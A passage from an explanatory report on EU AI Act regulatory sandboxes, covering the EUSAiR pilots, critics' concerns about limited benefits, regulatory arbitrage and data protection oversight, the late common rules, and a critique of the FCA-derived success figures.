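A joint sandbox could suit small states that lack staff or experience, but Ahern found no sign in mid-2025 that any government was pursuing one. Financial regulators offer few successful joint sandboxes to copy. Partners would also have to coordinate authorities from several countries, and Germany already needs a special duty of cooperation to coordinate its own.

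The EU offers more immediate help through EUSAiR (EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI), a two-year project funded by the Digital Europe programme. The project is meant to coordinate and support the introduction of sandboxes across the EU, according to its *Project Overview*. The European Digital Innovation Hubs network explains that the project team develops guides and templates for authorities and tests them in pilots with companies. The network has more than 150 regional centres, which can help a company work out which legal questions to bring to a sandbox and whether its system is ready.

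EUSAiR planned its pilots for October 2025 to June 2026, with room for up to 90 use cases, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. That capacity is more than seven times the number of systems admitted to Spain's sandbox. Companies of any size and from any sector could apply.

The procedure was much less demanding than Spain's. A company submitted a short proposal describing its system and its regulatory problem, and chose between advice and a digital test environment. It then discussed the case with the project team in a one-hour meeting. The European Commission told applicants that participation was free and that EUSAiR would claim no rights to their intellectual property. A second group was due to take part from January to March 2026.

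The EU also supports four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities for tests that need physical equipment. They cover farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The Commission and member states are putting more than €220 million into them over five years, according to the Future of Life Institute.

EUSAiR's pilots gave companies a place to ask questions while national sandboxes were being prepared, and the Bundesnetzagentur advertised the pilots to German companies for that purpose. Because EUSAiR is not a national competent authority, its pilots do not protect companies from fines or fulfil a member state's obligation to set up a sandbox.

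## Criticisms of the sandboxes and of the authorities that run them

Critics of the sandboxes mostly accept that companies need help with the AI Act, but they doubt that a sandbox offers enough in return for a regulator's scrutiny. They also expect the advice to vary between countries, and complain that it is unclear how AI and data protection authorities divide the work and that the common rules came too late. The legal benefits are indeed modest, and the rules were indeed late. Nobody can yet test whether companies will seek out lenient authorities, because there have been too few sandboxes to choose from. Supporters often cite figures from a British sandbox for financial firms, but these are weak evidence about AI.

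### Little in return for scrutiny

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that providers get very little for exposing themselves to a regulator. They remain liable for harm, and although they get protection from fines, they get no tax relief or similar incentive.

Ahern compares the sandbox with a company's other options. A provider that applies harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity, which no sandbox can give. It can also run its own real-world tests under Article 60 of the Act, or pay a private firm for a test environment with no regulator present. It can take simpler questions to the AI Office's service desk. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers and testing teams may think a sandbox would delay them and duplicate work they must do anyway.

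Companies may also fear having to show trade secrets to an authority that deals with their competitors, or letting it discover that their product is far from compliant. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2025), a think tank on data policy, wants regulators to protect confidential information and use their enforcement powers with restraint. It also wants them to publish exit reports or summaries, which is hard to reconcile with confidentiality. Under the Act, an authority can publish the full report only with the company's consent. But the draft common rules also mentioned publishing key findings, and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the Commission to clarify whether an authority could publish these after a company had refused consent.

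One remedy would be to give companies a presumption of conformity when they leave the sandbox. Claudio Novelli and co-authors, whose 2025 paper Ahern quotes, think this would make the later assessment simpler and faster. The objection is that a product with only limited testing could then look safer than it is. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which the sandbox gives an "assurance of compliance" and notified bodies still issue the certificate. Ahern also suggests requiring participants to insure against harm to third parties.

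The most attractive alternative to a sandbox, following the European standards for high-risk systems, is not fully available because the standards are late. Small companies may also lack the expertise to use the standards on their own. But The Regulatory Review notes doubts about whether small companies have the legal expertise to apply to a sandbox and work under its oversight, even if entry is free. Spain's experience supports those doubts, as nine applicants failed because their documents did not show that their system was high-risk.

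Spain received 44 applications for 12 places, so some companies want this kind of help. But the ratio depends as much on the number of places as on demand, and if SEDIA had offered 40 places, the same 44 applications would have suggested modest interest. The figure also leaves out companies that considered applying and decided against it.

Companies also risked little by disclosing their problems to SEDIA, which could not fine them under the Act. A call run by AESIA will be a better test of demand. For now, the criticism is more convincing when applied to large companies than to small ones with an unanswered legal question.

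### Unequal authorities and lenient sandboxes

A sandbox needs staff who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and close supervision takes a lot of their time. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that providers may choose the less strict sandboxes.

Companies might choose a national sandbox because its authority has a reputation for being friendly to technology, or because the authority knows too little to challenge what they tell it. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage". She wants the Commission and the AI Board to coordinate the national sandboxes closely, but she does not want to replace them with a central one. She also thinks some competition between authorities could be healthy if it leads them to give faster and more useful help.

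Authorities can diverge at every stage of a project. As the European Parliamentary Research Service explains, Novelli and co-authors divide the design of a sandbox into three phases:

| Phase | What the authority has to decide |
|---|---|
| Before testing | Which companies and systems can enter |
| During testing | How realistic the tests are, and how closely they reproduce later oversight |
| After testing | How participants leave, and how far the results simplify the conformity assessment |

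Novelli and co-authors want authorities to balance these choices so that the sandbox attracts companies and still ensures compliance. They would admit systems at different stages of development and give each a suitable track, because an early prototype needs different support from a nearly finished product. Ahern would leave early prototypes to laboratories and test facilities. She cites OECD advice that sandboxes are most useful at levels 7 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale.

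The Commission left the authorities to settle this disagreement. They may weigh a proposal's maturity against their own capacity, according to the final preamble reprinted by Europalov, so one country could accept a prototype that another rejects.

In other respects the Sandbox Implementing Regulation should make the sandboxes more alike. The Commission wants authorities to use common selection criteria and templates and to recognise each other's results. They have to justify any criteria they add. If they publish an exit report, it must be in an official EU language, preferably one that many companies abroad understand.

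However, common procedures do not give a small agency more engineers. Mutual recognition could even make regulatory arbitrage more attractive, because a favourable report from a lenient authority would also count in stricter countries. The benefit to companies would be limited, since authorities in those countries can still check the product.

There is good evidence that authorities differ. Spain worked with its participants for more than a year, Denmark advised BrainCapture over four meetings, and 16 states had no detailed public plan in mid-2025. Regulatory arbitrage is still a prediction, since no other sandbox was designed for the AI Act when Spain ran its pilot, and applicants to the pilot needed a base or a lead partner in Spain.

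Raposo sees the sandbox that the AI Office may set up as a real solution, at least on paper, for small developers who face practices that differ between countries. But few of them are likely to qualify for it.

### AI authorities and data protection authorities

Raposo finds it unclear who supervises a project that falls under several laws, and how Article 59 relates to the GDPR. Both set conditions for reusing personal data, and the GDPR has its own test for whether the reuse is compatible with the original purpose.

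Article 59 covers only public-interest systems, so a company would need another legal basis, such as consent, to train an ordinary commercial recruitment tool on old CVs. On 6 March 2026, the EDPS asked the Commission to say explicitly that participants still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. The Commission did not add this to the final preamble.

The EDPS made many other requests. The final preamble shows how the Commission dealt with some of them:

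| Request from the EDPS | Final preamble |
|---|---|
| State that a legal basis for using personal data is still necessary | Not included |
| Explain how the rules apply to a sandbox run by the EDPS, including the right of appeal | Not included |
| Consider mentioning sandboxes for particular technologies as well as sectors | Mentions only sectors |
| Clarify that AI authorities and other authorities should consult and assist each other | Partly met: other authorities should be involved "as appropriate" |
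| Remove the "economic viability" of a project as a selection criterion, or define it objectively | Discusses maturity but does not mention economic viability |
| Delete a reference to consulting the European Data Protection Board, which had received no such request | Deleted |

The EDPS objected to the viability criterion because authorities may find it difficult or impossible to judge whether a project will make money. It also wanted the articles changed so that, for example, each sandbox plan would list the categories of personal data and the safeguards for the people concerned, and authorities would consider, when selecting projects, which other regulators each one would need. The preamble does not show whether the Commission made those changes.

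The final text does address one of the critics' concerns. In January 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, warned that the proposal for an EU-level sandbox did not explicitly require a data protection authority to take part. Raposo repeated the concern on 1 September. The Commission wrote in the November preamble that the common rules apply to all AI regulatory sandboxes and that data protection authorities should supervise any use of personal data in them.

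The basic division of work is therefore clearer than Raposo suggests, but the preamble names no authority to settle conflicts between two regulators' advice. National arrangements such as Denmark's joint advice and Germany's duty of cooperation can reduce the problem. In other countries, a company should find out before it starts which authority will answer which question.

### Late rules and a later deadline

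The Commission published its draft common rules 16 months after the AI Act entered into force. It adopted the final version in November 2026, three months after the original deadline for the sandboxes. The European Parliamentary Research Service pointed out that, until then, member states had to design their sandboxes and train staff without common guidance. Ahern warned that states that started early might have to backtrack and relabel their sandboxes as pilots.

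Consultation took up part of the time. According to its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the Commission accepted responses to a survey on the draft until 13 January 2026, two weeks after the formal comment period ended. Respondents included the ADAPT Centre (2026), a research centre with staff at Trinity College Dublin.

In the recitals of the European Union's Digital Omnibus (2026), the European Parliament and Council blame delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. These delays are a good reason to give companies more time, but a weaker excuse for the governments, which were responsible for setting up the authorities and approved their own extension through the Council.

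Raposo mainly complains that the Omnibus moved dates without solving the underlying problems. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack that standard when the new date arrives. This criticism is partly unfair to the sandboxes, since extra time helps an agency that has yet to hire staff. But authorities now have less than nine months between the final rules and the new deadline.

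Despite the delay, agencies in Spain, Denmark and Germany started before the common rules existed. The delay mainly hurt companies in countries that waited for guidance, because those companies had no national authority to consult in a sandbox while they prepared for the Act.

### Where the success figures come from

Supporters of sandboxes often cite two figures that do not measure AI sandboxes: participants receive 6.6 times more investment and reach the market 40% faster. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used both in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), its plan for a sandbox covering AI across the economy. For both, it cited the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which draws its lessons from financial technology.

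The 40% figure comes from *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA reported that it processed the average application in about 40% less time than usual for both insurance intermediaries and payments firms entering the sandbox. This is the time the FCA took to decide on an application, which is only part of the time a product needs to reach the market.

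The FCA acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The samples were small, and the comparison left out the weeks of support that sandbox firms received before they applied. Many of these firms were also not comparable with ordinary applicants. Some wanted only a restricted authorisation for a test, for instance with a cap on customers, and the FCA assessed them in proportion to that smaller activity.

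The 6.6 figure is harder to trace. A minister's answer of 17 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes it to a comparison between participants and non-participants in an earlier FCA sandbox, but it is unclear which calculation produced it. DSIT also made a stronger claim, that companies could expect 6.6 times more investment than they would get without a sandbox. A difference between two groups of firms does not show how much a participating firm would have raised without the sandbox.

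Selection alone could produce a large difference in funds raised. Suppose a regulator admits 25 promising firms that would have raised £5 million each anyway and rejects 75 weaker ones that raise £1 million each. The participants raise five times as much per firm, although the sandbox has added nothing. The FCA does select for promise, choosing firms with genuine innovations and well-developed test plans. According to its *Theme 4*, the FCA accepted only 10% of sandbox applicants in 2025/26 and gave priority to those ready to test and seek authorisation quickly.

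A few successful firms can also raise the average. Of the 15 start-ups in the FCA's first group, six raised a combined £135 million. About two years later, 76% of the firms that tested in that group were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had rejected. Some of that gap may exist because the FCA picked firms that were already more likely to survive.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) dealt with selection more carefully by comparing firms already in the FCA sandbox with firms that entered later, so both groups had passed the same selection. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000, over the following two years, and its probability of raising any capital by 50%. Matching participants with outsiders of similar age, industry and location gave almost the same result for the amount raised. The sandbox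 probably helped firms raise money, but by far less than a factor of 6.6.

Evaluations of this kind are rare. Harry Armstrong of the innovation foundation Nesta told Raconteur that there was very little robust evidence on such programmes anywhere.

Even the better estimates do not transfer directly to AI. A British financial firm often cannot trade without authorisation from the FCA, which also advises it in the sandbox. Most providers of AI systems for the listed high-risk uses assess their own conformity, so they have no wait for authorisation that a sandbox could shorten. For a medical device, an independent notified body still decides whether it conforms.

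The effect on investment might partly carry over to AI sandboxes. Cornelli and colleagues found signs that investors treated admission to the FCA's sandbox as a mark of quality and that the FCA's advice reduced uncertainty about regulation. An AI sandbox can offer similar advice, but admission would be a weaker signal if authorities provide the broad access that the AI Act calls for.

Spain could supply better evidence by following all 41 applicants it assessed. SEDIA chose the best two in each sector, so it admitted some applicants that scored lower than some it rejected. Comparing how long these two groups take to comply, and how much money the companies among them raise, would reduce selection bias, although 12 participants are too few for a precise estimate.
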